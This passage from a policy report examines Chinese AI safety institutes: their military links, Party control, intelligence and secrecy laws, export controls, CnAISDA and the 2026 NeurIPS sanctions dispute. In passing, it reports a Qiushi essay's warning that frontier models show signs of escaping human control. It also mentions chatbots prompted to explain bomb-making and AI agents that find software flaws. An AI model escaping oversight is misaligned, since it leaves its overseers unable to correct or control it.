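The Zhejiang Lab partnership is hard to judge because neither the foundation nor NTD identifies the CETC unit involved or describes the joint work. CETC has dozens of semi-autonomous research institutes and hundreds of commercial subsidiaries. Its products include power plant equipment, but its Nanjing institute advertises products to help with military decision-making and won five of the PLA contracts in CSET's data. A joint project with the Nanjing institute would be much more worrying than one on power plants.

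Zhejiang Lab's partnerships with six PLA institutes are stronger evidence, because the partner is the military itself. But these too could be shared weapons projects or signed statements of goodwill that led to nothing, and the foundation doesn't say what they involve.

SAIRI helped develop an AI-assisted system for shooting training in 2023. NTD doesn't name the customer, which could be the military, the police or a group of competitive shooters. SAIRI's police links are clearer. Its collaborators include the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which is responsible for technical surveillance and digital forensics. In 2024 SAIRI also signed contracts with SenseTime and the speech-recognition company iFlytek, which both supply the Chinese police. For a foreign university worried about human rights, these links may be a bigger problem than Lu Jun's career.

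One could also connect SAIRI with the PLA through iFlytek, though this would not show that SAIRI did anything for the PLA. iFlytek Digital won 20 of the contracts in CSET's data, more than any other firm without declared state ownership. It was a subsidiary of iFlytek until 2021, and iFlytek executives were among the beneficiaries when it changed hands. Similar chains of companies and people would connect a great many Chinese technology organisations with the PLA.

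The investigation also overstates some of its evidence from papers. The foundation describes AlphaTracker, a joint project with American universities, as capable of "continuous monitoring of individuals in crowded or obscured settings". According to NTD's article, AlphaTracker is a tool for studying animal behaviour. Someone might adapt it to track people, but the investigation gives no evidence that anyone has. Likewise, the foundation warns that medical imaging techniques from a project with Stanford "can be extended" to identifying people on a large scale.

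Strategy Risks answers this objection in a passage about Zhejiang Lab that NTD quotes, arguing that the risk comes from "structural embedding with state defense actors", whatever the projects are about. On this view, even a harmless paper brings skill and prestige to a laboratory that also serves the security forces, so a foreign partner should judge the laboratory rather than the paper. This is a reasonable argument for refusing to work with a body whose main business is surveillance or weapons, but it is weaker for a large institution that does many things. Tsinghua has a better documented record of military contracts than Zhejiang Lab, so anyone who applied the argument consistently would also have to stop working with Tsinghua's medical researchers.

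### Peng Cheng Laboratory's research

No study here identifies a military contract for Peng Cheng. The strongest evidence of a military link remains MERICS's report that the PLA is believed to practise cyberattacks on the laboratory's cyber range. MERICS also notes that several of the laboratory's divisions work on AI and networks for future aerospace and unmanned systems. It thinks the research on interactive media could be used for information operations, meaning attempts to influence what people in other countries believe.

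Topics like these show what a laboratory could offer an army, but not whether the army has asked for it. Some are also weaker evidence of military ties than they look. Gao Wen, the director, wants to improve the "City Brain", a computer system for managing a city. MERICS traces the idea to the US Air Force, which developed it for combat decisions, but plenty of civilian technology has military origins. MERICS's concern about smart cities and domestic surveillance seems better founded.

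### Counting shared papers

Another way to look for defence links is to search large databases of scientific papers for authors at military-linked bodies. This method produces the biggest numbers in the debate, and they're easy to misread.

*AI Entanglements*, a 2023 MERICS study by Arcesati, Chang and colleagues, covers 36,951 AI papers from 2017 to 2022 that had at least one author at an institution in China and one at an institution in the EU, the UK, Norway or Switzerland. The study draws on OpenAlex, an open database of academic papers, and excludes papers with more than 20 authors. Peng Cheng's 556 papers with Europe-based colleagues over the same years would be about 1.5 per cent of that total.

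Some of the papers are plainly about weapons. A 2017 paper by Cranfield University in England and the Beijing Institute of Technology is about missile guidance and control. The Beijing institute is one of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities that work closely with the PLA and the arms industry. In other papers, a military use is harder to see. The study's examples of work that could aid Chinese information operations include a paper on changing people's clothes in pictures, by Leiden University and the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. The technique might help someone make fake images, but it also has an obvious use for fashion retailers.

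Arcesati and colleagues include the Institute of Automation in their examples of research relevant to surveillance. The institute worked with the University of Oulu in Finland on detecting attempts to fool facial recognition, for instance by holding up a photograph. Both police and banks could use this work. Arcesati and colleagues selected their examples by topic and by Chinese partner, so the examples show that such collaborations exist but not how common they are.

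The database often lists work by a university's research divisions under the university as a whole. Many Chinese universities have both civilian and defence divisions, so a count of papers co-written with such a university doesn't show which kind of division the co-author belonged to.

Strider, an American company, has produced the most quotable totals. It sells tools for screening research partners, employees and suppliers for links to foreign states, and in October 2026 it announced a five-year Pentagon contract. Like Strategy Risks, it makes money from concern about the problem it studies. Strider's *From Innovation to Weaponization* (2025) argues that joint research with PLA-affiliated institutes makes American science more likely to strengthen China's military directly.

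Strider counted more than 23,000 papers that researchers at American organisations had written with over 50 such institutes since 2017. Its headline figure was more than 100,000 "instances of collaboration", or over four per paper, probably because a paper with several authors on each side counts several times. The figure doesn't mean there were 100,000 joint projects. Strider also found that collaboration had declined modestly since 2019.

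Strider found more than 8,000 UK papers since 2020, involving over 5,000 UK-based researchers. Nearly 400, or about 5 per cent, were written with the National University of Defense Technology, which answers to the Party's Central Military Commission. These are the hardest to defend because the co-authors there work for the armed forces. MERICS notes that the UK is second only to the US in papers with Chinese co-authors, so a high British total is otherwise not very surprising.

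Strider's examples also need checking. Its British announcement lists "laser-directed energy deposition" among areas with clear military relevance. The term refers to building up or repairing metal parts with a laser, not to a laser weapon. Both arms makers and civilian manufacturers use the technique.

Above all, Strider's totals provide almost no evidence about the AI safety institutes. They cover science and engineering in general, and the Chinese bodies Strider names as its targets are PLA research organisations, state arms companies and the Seven Sons. BAAI, Shanghai AI Lab and Tsinghua belong to none of these groups. The totals are, however, good evidence that Western universities have had a lot of contact with China's defence researchers.

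Narrower definitions give much smaller numbers. CRSI (2026), a study of individual Chinese laboratories by the Center for Research Security and Integrity, found nearly 1,800 papers from January 2019 to July 2025 that involved both American researchers and Chinese defence laboratories, according to Li (2026), in *Chinese Defense Labs Exploit Nearly $1 Billion in US Research Funds*. The periods differ, but much of the gap with Strider's 23,000 is probably because CRSI counts particular laboratories, while Strider counts whole universities and companies. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Fox in the Henhouse* looked only at papers that acknowledged Pentagon support and had Chinese partners. It found that just over half, more than 700, involved bodies affiliated with China's defence research and industry.

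### From a record to a weapon

A contract shows that an institute agreed to do paid work for the military. A co-authored paper shows that people worked together. A shared parent body or a cooperation agreement shows only that they had an opportunity to work together.

None of these would show by itself that AI safety research reached a weapon. To show that, someone would have to trace a particular method or piece of code from a safety project into a military system. For example, if a team at the Institute of Automation learned a new way of testing AI agents from a British partner, a later PLA contract for the same method with the same engineers would be strong evidence of a transfer. The institute's existing contract on magnetic anomalies shows that it accepts military work, but it wouldn't be evidence of that transfer. None of the studies described here traces safety research into a military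 system.

Foreign partners usually have to decide long before such proof could exist, so it makes sense to combine several weaker signs. RAND Europe, part of the American research organisation RAND, has tried to do this systematically. In 2026 it published a directory of 50 research units at the Chinese Academy of Sciences to help universities, companies and governments vet partners (University of Marburg, *RAND Europe Launches Chinese Academy of Sciences Directory*, 2026).

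RAND scores each unit from 0 to 4 on six indicators: defence advisory posts, defence awards, defence funding, defence laboratories, military patents and joint research with defence bodies. It then uses fixed rules to put each unit in a category. For example, a unit with two scores of 4 is a "core defence partner", and one with one 4 and two 3s is a "regular defence partner". A unit with no score above 2 counts as civilian, unless it has too many zeros to tell. RAND put 17 of the 50 units in the core category, according to The Wire China's *The Long Arm of the Chinese Academy of Sciences*.

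RAND's *National Space Science Center*, the profile of one institute in the directory, rates the centre as a regular defence partner because it scored 4 for advisory posts, 3 for funding and 3 for joint research. The top score for advisory posts seems generous, since the profile's only example is a leader of the centre who heads the scientific group for a probe to the edge of the solar system. The space agency behind the mission answers to China's defence-industry administration, but few people would regard the probe as a weapons project. The score for joint research has a firmer basis. Between 2021 and 2025 the centre's researchers wrote 478 papers with defence bodies, and 36 per cent of its authors took part in at least one.

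A laboratory at the centre boasts on its website of its contributions to national security. RAND doesn't treat this as firm evidence of defence research, because laboratories at the academy routinely write such things to show support for government policy and protect their funding. The same caution should apply to institutes whose Chinese-language statements praise military-civil fusion, because the praise sometimes reflects what a state-funded body is expected to write rather than real work.

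### The PLA and open models

BAAI and Shanghai AI Lab both release AI models that anyone, including the PLA, can download. If a military unit uses one, the developer may have had no part in it and may never find out.

The PLA wants this kind of technology. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), another CSET study, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. In one, the PLA sought to use "large foundation models" to work with video, images, speech, text and code from news and government sources. The study's summary also refers to evidence that the PLA is using Chinese language models trained on American chips, but doesn't attribute those models to any institute.

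Requests show what the PLA hoped to buy but don't confirm what it received. The documents are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues didn't cite individual requests because they were sensitive, so outsiders can't easily check them. Many requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and the PLA was trying to attract companies that hadn't worked with it before. A small company with three months to build a prototype would probably start from a free model, which is one way open models might enter military systems.

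If that model came from BAAI, a foreign partner would learn little about BAAI from the fact, because the company could have used an American open model in the same way and BAAI can't know who is behind most of its downloads. Evidence that BAAI itself worked for the PLA might be a payment, a special version of a model that BAAI never published, or BAAI engineers helping a military unit adapt one. The US accuses BAAI of this more serious kind of involvement.

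The distinction matters most for security. An institute may still be able to keep a foreign partner's unpublished tests private if the PLA only downloads its models, but it is a much riskier recipient if its engineers help the PLA adapt models, even if it publishes everything else it does. The difference matters less in joint work on an open model, since every improvement the partners release is available to the PLA either way.

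Peng Cheng's position is different because it provides computing as well as software. Its "Cloud Brain" now helps run DeepSeek's R1 model on Chinese chips. If the PLA used that service, Peng Cheng would be supplying the PLA and would be much more likely to know about the use than a developer whose model the PLA had downloaded. MERICS names no military users.

Shanghai AI Lab has the fewest recorded defence links of the institutes. It isn't among the leading defence suppliers identified by CSET, and its director came from commercial companies, not the arms industry. This is mildly reassuring, but a laboratory that did secret military work could have the same public record.

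### Evidence for each institute

In the table below, "direct" means that a study identifies military contracts the institution won. "Indirect" covers partnerships, shared staff, a shared parent body, and informed beliefs that no public document confirms. "None found" means that the studies described above identify no defence link, though a secret link or a single small contract remains possible.

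CAICT barely meets the threshold for an indirect defence link. Its parent ministry also oversees the Seven Sons, so the ministry could easily pass CAICT's work to defence researchers, but there is no evidence that it has.

The grades don't closely match the US lists. BAAI is on the Entity List, while the Institute of Automation, with five known military contracts, had no entry under its own name in July 2026. The US government may have secret evidence, or it may have cared more about BAAI's large AI models than about a few small contracts elsewhere.

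| Institute | Evidence of a defence link | Kind of link | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Direct | Five military AI contracts in 2023 and 2024 | Whether the teams involved also do safety research |
| Tsinghua University | Direct | Seven military AI contracts; agreements with two missile and space companies | Whether its AI policy institutes have any connection with this work |
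| Zhejiang Lab | Indirect | Partnerships with six PLA institutes and CETC | What the partners do together |
| SAIRI | Indirect | Director from CETC; a founding university with 15 military AI contracts | Whether SAIRI itself has worked for the military |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory | Indirect | Reported belief that the PLA uses its cyber range | Whether the belief is correct |
| CAICT | Indirect | Same parent ministry as the Seven Sons | Whether the ministry passes on CAICT's work |
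| BAAI | None found | US accusation of developing models for defence purposes | What unpublished evidence the US has |
| Shanghai AI Lab | None found | None | Whether it does work that open records don't cover |

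## Party and state control over the institutes

The Communist Party has organisations inside China's state-backed AI institutes and a strong say in who leads them. Chinese law also obliges the institutes to help the intelligence services. A foreign partner should therefore assume that the Chinese state can obtain any private material it gives them, even if an institute has no defence contracts. These ties to the state could also make the institutes worth talking to, if having them helps the institutes' warnings about AI reach the leadership. Several of their scientists have access to senior officials but little authority of their own.

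### Party organisations and appointments

The Party's constitution requires every workplace with at least three full Party members, including research institutes, to form a Party organisation. How much that organisation decides depends on the institute's legal form. At a public university such as Tsinghua, the Party committee takes the major decisions and the president works under its leadership. University presidents are generally Party officials themselves, which keeps research priorities in line with national goals, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

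BAAI and Shanghai AI Lab are New R&D Institutes. Under guidelines the science ministry issued in 2019, such institutes should adopt a charter under which a council or board makes the major decisions and a director runs the institute. They should also set up a Party organisation to provide political guidance. Formally, this organisation has less power than its counterpart at a university, but the governments that founded the institutes can also exert influence through the council.

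Much of a Party officer's daily work concerns people. At the AI college of Tianjin University of Science and Technology, which isn't one of the institutes discussed here, the deputy Party secretary manages staff appointments, propaganda, discipline and students' ideological education, according to the university's *Leadership* page. These duties don't include choosing experiments, but an officer who handles promotions and complaints can easily make a scientist more careful about what she says to foreigners.

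The Party also controls senior appointments. In June 2026 Huang Jianfa, who runs the Party's personnel department day to day, said that the Party manages all "cadres" (people in positions of public authority) and that its central leadership must keep the final say over them. Excerpts from his speech appear in the Party's main newspaper, 人民日报 (*全国党建工作座谈会发言摘编*, 2026). In practice, lower-level Party committees fill most posts.

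Sometimes one person is both Party secretary and president of an institute. Liu Tieyan holds both posts at Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, according to 千龙网's *北京市优秀共产党员、北京市优秀党务工作者和北京市先进基层党组织名单* (2026), a list of Party members whom the city honoured. The list also includes Huang Tiejun, a former head of BAAI. Membership alone is weak evidence of a scientist's views, because the Party has about 100 million members and joining helps many careers.

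Below the top posts, researchers may have a good deal of freedom. Zhou Bowen told 范 and 江 that young researchers at Shanghai AI Lab choose the academic committees that set the direction of each field, divide up resources and judge results. One doctoral student whose idea won support ended up leading a bigger team than some senior researchers. Zhou has an interest in making his laboratory sound attractive, but the account is plausible, because a laboratory competing with companies for talent can't run everything by command. However, a foreign partner who wants a candid view of Chinese regulation needs researchers who are free to criticise government policy, not just to choose their own experiments.

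### Money, projects and travel

Officials who fund an institute also tell it what they expect. In September 2026 Shanghai's Party secretary, Chen Jining, visited the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a two-year-old AI school run jointly by a central ministry and the city. He told its staff and students to serve major national strategic needs and join in "organised research", meaning projects planned from above, and urged them to take on risky basic research, according to 上海市人民政府's *加快向全球顶尖的人工智能学院进发！陈吉宁调研上海创智学院* (2026), the city government's report of the visit. Instructions this broad leave scientists much freedom to choose their research, but they would make it awkward to refuse a specific request from a ministry.

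BAAI seems to decide much of its own research direction. Its president, Wang Zhongyuan, told the Beijing News in June 2026 that it takes on major AI research that universities and companies don't want to do. It has left large language models to companies that grew out of it, such as Zhipu, and now concentrates on "world models", which predict how physical situations develop. City leaders still take a close interest in it. Yin Yong, Beijing's mayor and deputy Party secretary, spoke at the opening of its 2025 conference, according to Beijing Daily's *BAAI Conference 2025 Opens, Yin Yong Attends and Delivers Remarks* (2025).

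Scientists who handle state secrets need official approval to leave the country, and staff of public institutions normally need their employer's approval to travel abroad for work. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States. The advice was not a published ban, and some visits continue. In October 2026 a delegation from Concordia AI briefed technical staff at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco (Maxwell 2026, *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI*). Concordia isn't a state-backed institute, so its visit doesn't show that a BAAI or Peng Cheng scientist could have made the same trip.

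### The duty to help the intelligence services

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, passed in 2017, requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they know about it. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies ask for this help. Anyone who obstructs their work can face up to 15 days in detention, or prosecution in serious cases.

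American officials have read Article 7 as letting the intelligence agencies demand almost anything from anyone. Huawei's lawyers answered that it does not let the agencies force manufacturers to put backdoors in their equipment. Supporters of the narrower reading cite the phrase "in accordance with the law" and Article 8, which says that intelligence work must respect human rights and the lawful interests of individuals and organisations.

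This dispute is mostly about how far China can use its companies abroad, and it matters less for a shared safety test. If a British institute sends unpublished test questions to a laboratory in Shanghai, an intelligence officer would only have to ask the laboratory for a file it already holds in China. Even on the narrow reading, the laboratory would struggle to refuse, and the secrecy duty could stop it from telling the British about the request. The US government can also secretly order companies to hand over data, but an American company can challenge the order before a court that sometimes rules against the government.

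Because of the law, a confidentiality agreement with a Chinese institute protects against careless staff and commercial rivals but not against the Chinese state. The law isn't evidence that any Chinese agency has asked for AI safety material, but a partner that can't accept the risk should keep the test on its own computers and share only the scores.

### State secrets and data

China's secrecy law, revised in 2024, covers science and technology as well as defence and foreign affairs, and it lets the secrecy authorities add other matters. The revision also requires state bodies to protect "work secrets", meaning information that isn't a state secret but whose release would do some harm. Critics say that a researcher can't know in advance what this covers. Others are less worried, because officials must follow a formal procedure to classify something and ordinary research is very unlikely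 to qualify. Both views are probably right, depending on which AI system is tested and what the test finds. A finding that a free Chinese chatbot gives bad medical advice is unlikely to be secret, but a finding that a ministry's AI assistant leaks documents could well be.

The Data Security Law of 2021 restricts sending "important data" abroad without a security assessment. The term is vague, but the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, narrowed it in March 2024. Organisations may now assume that their data isn't "important" unless the authorities have said so, and data from academic cooperation needs no assessment if it contains neither important data nor personal information. A table of test scores should therefore need no assessment, but records of real users' conversations with a chatbot might, because people tell chatbots personal things.

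The same law forbids giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without government approval. AI safety institutes are neither, but the American one, CAISI, belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces export controls. A cautious Chinese lawyer might therefore want approval before sending CAISI anything about Chinese models and chips.

### Software flaws

Three Chinese authorities issued rules in 2021 that require makers of software and hardware to report security flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. The rules only encourage independent researchers to report flaws, but they bar anyone who finds one from giving unpublished details to foreigners other than the product's maker.

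Central reporting of flaws can help a government warn possible victims quickly, but it can also let the government's own hackers learn of a flaw before anyone has fixed it. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a study by Cary and Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reported that the ministry shares incoming reports with other bodies, including some that work for the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service.

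It isn't clear how far the rules apply to AI. They plainly cover a flaw in the software that runs a model, but they weren't written to address prompts that make a chatbot explain how to build a bomb. One could also argue that the ban on telling foreigners doesn't apply to private exchanges, because it appears in an article about publishing flaws, but a state-backed institute would be unwise to rely on that argument.

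Suppose a British institute and Shanghai AI Lab together test how well an AI agent can hack, and the agent finds a previously unknown flaw in a widely used web server. If the British team notices the flaw first and tells its partner, the laboratory may pass it to the ministry, which would welcome it. If the laboratory notices it first, it may tell the server's maker but probably not the British team, so information would flow more easily into China than out. The partners could avoid most of this problem by testing the agent on made-up programs with planted flaws and sharing only how many it found.

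*如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), an essay in Qiushi, the Party's main theory journal, complains that countries differ on which AI flaws to report, how serious they must be and when to disclose them. It says that in 2026 single flaws in widely used open AI models harmed companies in dozens of countries, and that conflicting rules delayed the response. It doesn't mention that China's own rules are among the obstacles.

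### The October 2026 draft export catalogue

China also controls which technologies can leave the country. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export-control catalogue, banning the export of 14 and restricting 26. Of the 40, 23 concern AI. They include the core technology of large language models and the use of AI to find software flaws or to write and alter malicious code, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The strictest AI provisions would ban exporting the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work, as Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reported.

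The draft does not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers, or access to a model over the internet. A foreign institute could therefore still send test questions to a Chinese model running in China. Joint research that uses overseas resources could qualify for automatic licences. The public could comment until 15 November, but exporters had to start registering transfers of the listed technologies with the commerce ministry immediately, including transfers already under way. This requirement lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

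The most important item for evaluation exchange covers using AI to find software flaws. A list of scores hardly counts as a technology, but a tool that uses an AI agent to search a program for weaknesses might. The draft would also ban exporting techniques for modifying dangerous microbes, which could affect the answer key for a test of biological risk.

An American needs a US licence to send BAAI an unpublished testing tool, and BAAI might need a Chinese licence to send one of its own in return. Any government would have good reason to keep hacking tools at home, so the Chinese restriction isn't a sign of hostility to safety work. But like the American rules, it would most restrict tests that are too dangerous to publish.

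### CnAISDA

CnAISDA shows that Chinese experts can create an international body with the state's approval but little of its power. Its founders were well-connected scholars who had worried about AI for years, including Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist who won the Turing Award, his field's highest prize; Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, China's cabinet; and Zeng Yi of the Institute of Automation, who has warned the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, became its best-known advocate.

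The idea of a Chinese AI safety institute took shape after the UK and the US announced their own in November 2023. Several Chinese speakers welcomed the idea at BAAI's conference in June 2024, and in July the Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. Singer and colleagues reconstructed these events from interviews and Chinese documents. The government avoided choosing a winner by backing a network, which debuted at an event alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

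DigiChina listed the network's eight members as BAAI, CAICT, the Institute of Automation, Shanghai AI Lab, Tsinghua, Peking University, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). CCID, a large organisation under the industry ministry, stands out because it had done little on AI safety. Part of it works with the military industry, offering testing services and helping to develop products from military-civilian innovation. The network therefore includes a link to the arms sector, though nothing suggests that CCID joined to collect foreign research. Singer and colleagues think it may be there to provide administrative support or represent industry.

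CnAISDA is a network that mainly represents China in discussions with foreign institutes and also advises the government. Some of its members test AI models, but the network itself doesn't. In 2025 it had no staff or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. Its founding document calls for agreed red lines, early warning thresholds for AI that could threaten human existence, and ways to stop dangerous models from spreading. "Safety" comes before "development" in its English name but after it in its Chinese name.

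It is less clear whether CnAISDA speaks for the government. Fu wrote that it had government support, and an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's powerful planning agency, confirmed this in public, according to AI Frontiers. But its leading figures have no formal authority to negotiate, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, a 2026 study of who controls AI policy in both countries. A foreign institute can reasonably treat CnAISDA as a source of expert views that Beijing finds acceptable, but it should not treat an agreement with CnAISDA as a promise by China.

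Fu's article on the launch also shows why independence is hard to judge. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, has warned that releasing powerful models openly could be catastrophic. Fu disagreed, arguing that openness makes problems easier to find. Many Western researchers agree with her, but the argument also serves China's interests, because Chinese companies are among the leading developers of open models.

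### Does control bring influence?

Party control clearly weakens an institute's independence. An institute whose leaders owe their jobs to the Party will rarely contradict it in front of foreigners, and it can't promise to keep foreign partners' secrets from the state. On this reading, its statements about AI risk mostly reflect what the government is willing to let it say.

Party ties may make a Chinese partner more useful than independence would, because Chinese leaders take much of their technical advice from academics inside the system. A scientist without those ties might speak more freely but have no influence. Two scientists inside the system have addressed Party leaders directly, and few Western safety researchers have had a comparable audience. Gao Wen of Peng Cheng led a study session on AI for Xi Jinping and the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, in 2018, according to The Wire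 China. Zhou Bowen lectured Shanghai's Party leaders on AI development and governance in August 2026, according to 第一财经's *奋力把上海打造成为人工智能发展和治理创新高地！市委中心组学习会开展专题学习* (2026).

Access to Party leaders doesn't necessarily give Zhou and Gao influence over them, though. Shanghai's Party secretary set out six tasks at Zhou's lecture, and better safety governance came fifth, after research, industry, the business environment and talent. Gao led the Politburo session three years before he published his paper on the dangers of highly capable AI, so the session isn't evidence that he warned the leadership about them.

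Writing for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank concerned with American competition with China, Channing Lee argues in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) that China's main debate is about control and speed. The security ministry and the internet regulator want to keep the Party's grip on information, while the planning agency and the industry ministry want AI in use everywhere as fast as possible. She finds that people who worry about AI escaping human control have far less institutional authority than either camp.

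Her main evidence is an essay that Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, published in September 2026 in a magazine run by the internet regulator. Chen described six kinds of risk, beginning with threats to the Party's rule, such as hostile forces using fake videos and automated accounts to stir up unrest. He also warned that Chinese users leak sensitive data by entering it into foreign AI products, and he called for a platform to monitor AI risks, stricter security reviews and new laws, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). He didn't want to slow AI down, and called innovation "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement", as translated in Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026).

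The essay is good evidence of what worries the security service, and its complaint about foreign AI products could make an institute nervous about running sensitive tests on an American model. It is weaker evidence about the leadership as a whole, because a spy chief in China or the United States would be expected to write about spies and unrest.

By contrast, the Qiushi essay of November 2026 warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, that AI could develop goals people didn't intend during an "intelligence explosion" (a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in ability), and that this might threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong forum post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).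 Eleven days later, the journal's website repeated the passage in a shorter article, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026), so its editors evidently still stood by it.

Yao, Zeng and other Chinese scientists have voiced these same fears for years, and Lee wrote before the essay came out. The scientists may have helped persuade the Party, but the essay doesn't credit them or their institutes, and the fears could also have reached the Party in other ways. By September, warnings from researchers at the American developer Anthropic were already attracting attention in China, where officials had been preparing for some of the same dangers, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

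The essay's recommendations are also cautious. It calls for AI to remain under human control and for monitoring and emergency plans, but not for slower development. It blames other countries' export controls and distrust between the great powers for the difficulty of assessing risks jointly. It would start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, rather than with exchanging evaluations of dangerous abilities. Some readers take the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

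Other state experts are less worried. *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that highly capable AI might escape control, but ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon.

The Chinese scientists therefore seem to have more influence over what officials worry about than over what those officials do. That influence is useful in a dialogue, but less useful to a foreign government that wants a commitment, because the scientists would have to persuade the security and industry ministries to honour it. Their American counterparts have a milder version of the same problem, since CAISI tests the most advanced models but can't stop a company from releasing one. A Chinese rule that burdened developers, such as a duty to delay releasing a model that failed a test for dangerous abilities, would be much better evidence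 of influence.

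## Effects on joint research, universities and conferences

Some American universities and conference organisers have restricted contact with Chinese institutions more than US law required. In January 2025 the University of Michigan ended a 20-year partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong University, more than a year before the Pentagon listed the Chinese university. In March 2026 the organisers of a leading AI conference announced a ban on papers from a wide range of sanctioned bodies, but narrowed it four days later during a Chinese boycott. It is much harder to tell whether the US lists have reduced joint work on AI safety. The share of AI papers written jointly by American and Chinese scientists was already falling years before the US listed BAAI, and visa problems and political tension also limit collaboration.

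### The NeurIPS dispute, day by day

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the most important AI conferences, and getting a paper through its peer review can greatly help a researcher's career. Because the foundation that runs NeurIPS is in California, it must obey US sanctions law wherever the conference takes place.

On 23 March 2026, the foundation published a handbook for that year's conference. In it, the foundation wrote that US law prohibited it from providing "services", including peer review and publishing, to people representing sanctioned institutions, so it couldn't accept their papers. The handbook linked to a search tool of the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that enforces sanctions. The tool includes the SDN list but also milder ones. According to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an analysis for people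 who work in AI, one of these milder lists covers Chinese companies with alleged military ties, such as Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, and only stops Americans from trading their securities.

BAAI and Peng Cheng Laboratory are on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which is separate from the Treasury's lists, so being on it would not have made them appear in the tool. But the handbook also mentioned "trade restrictions", so a BAAI scientist could easily have concluded that the ban applied to her.

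On 25 March 2026, the China Computer Federation, a professional society, asked Chinese computer scientists not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it. It also threatened to remove the conference from its catalogue of recommended venues, according to *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!* (2026) in the newspaper 光明日报. The threat was serious because Chinese universities use the catalogue when deciding on promotions.

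On Thursday, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of technology professionals, accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges" (Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*). Individual researchers were already withdrawing. Two at the Chinese company Tencent declined senior roles at the conference, and Jiang Nan of the University of Illinois refused to review for the first time since 2020, according to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no ties to a listed body, also refused. NeurIPS's first response, posted that Thursday, was vague and did not include an apology.

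On 27 March 2026, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) stopped accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS. In its *Statement* (2026), CAST said it would redirect the money to Chinese conferences and to foreign ones that "respect the rights and interests of Chinese scholars", and would no longer count NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative achievements when scientists applied for its projects. NeurIPS reversed its own policy soon afterwards, Baptista reported for Reuters.

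In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) wrote that the linked tool covered "a significantly broader set of restrictions" than the conference had to follow. It blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and denied intending to restrict participation beyond its legal obligations.

The current rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, bars anyone on the SDN list and anyone the foundation "reasonably believes" to represent or be affiliated with someone on it. Institutions that are only on other lists may submit papers, so scientists at BAAI and Peng Cheng can take part unless the Treasury also puts their institutes on the SDN list. Tang counts about 873 Chinese entities on that list, which news reports often describe as one for terrorists and drug traffickers. The corrected rule mistakenly places OFAC in the State Department instead of the Treasury.

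### Caution beyond the law

According to *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*, the US restricts business with the organisations on the milder lists but has no rules about publishing their papers or letting them attend conferences. NeurIPS had therefore announced a much broader ban than the US government had asked for. A foundation has reason to be overcautious, because breaking sanctions law risks a penalty, while turning away a lawful paper normally risks nothing. In this case, however, NeurIPS faced the boycott.

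Even the narrower rule may be stricter than necessary, because no court has decided whether peer review is a prohibited service. According to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*, OFAC in 2004 reversed a ruling that would have required journals to seek government permission to edit papers from embargoed countries. The reversal let journals keep reviewing work from countries such as Iran and Cuba, but it doesn't settle what they may do for a person or company on the SDN list. Yasser Roudi, a professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that NeurIPS could at least have disclosed whether it had asked OFAC for an exemption.

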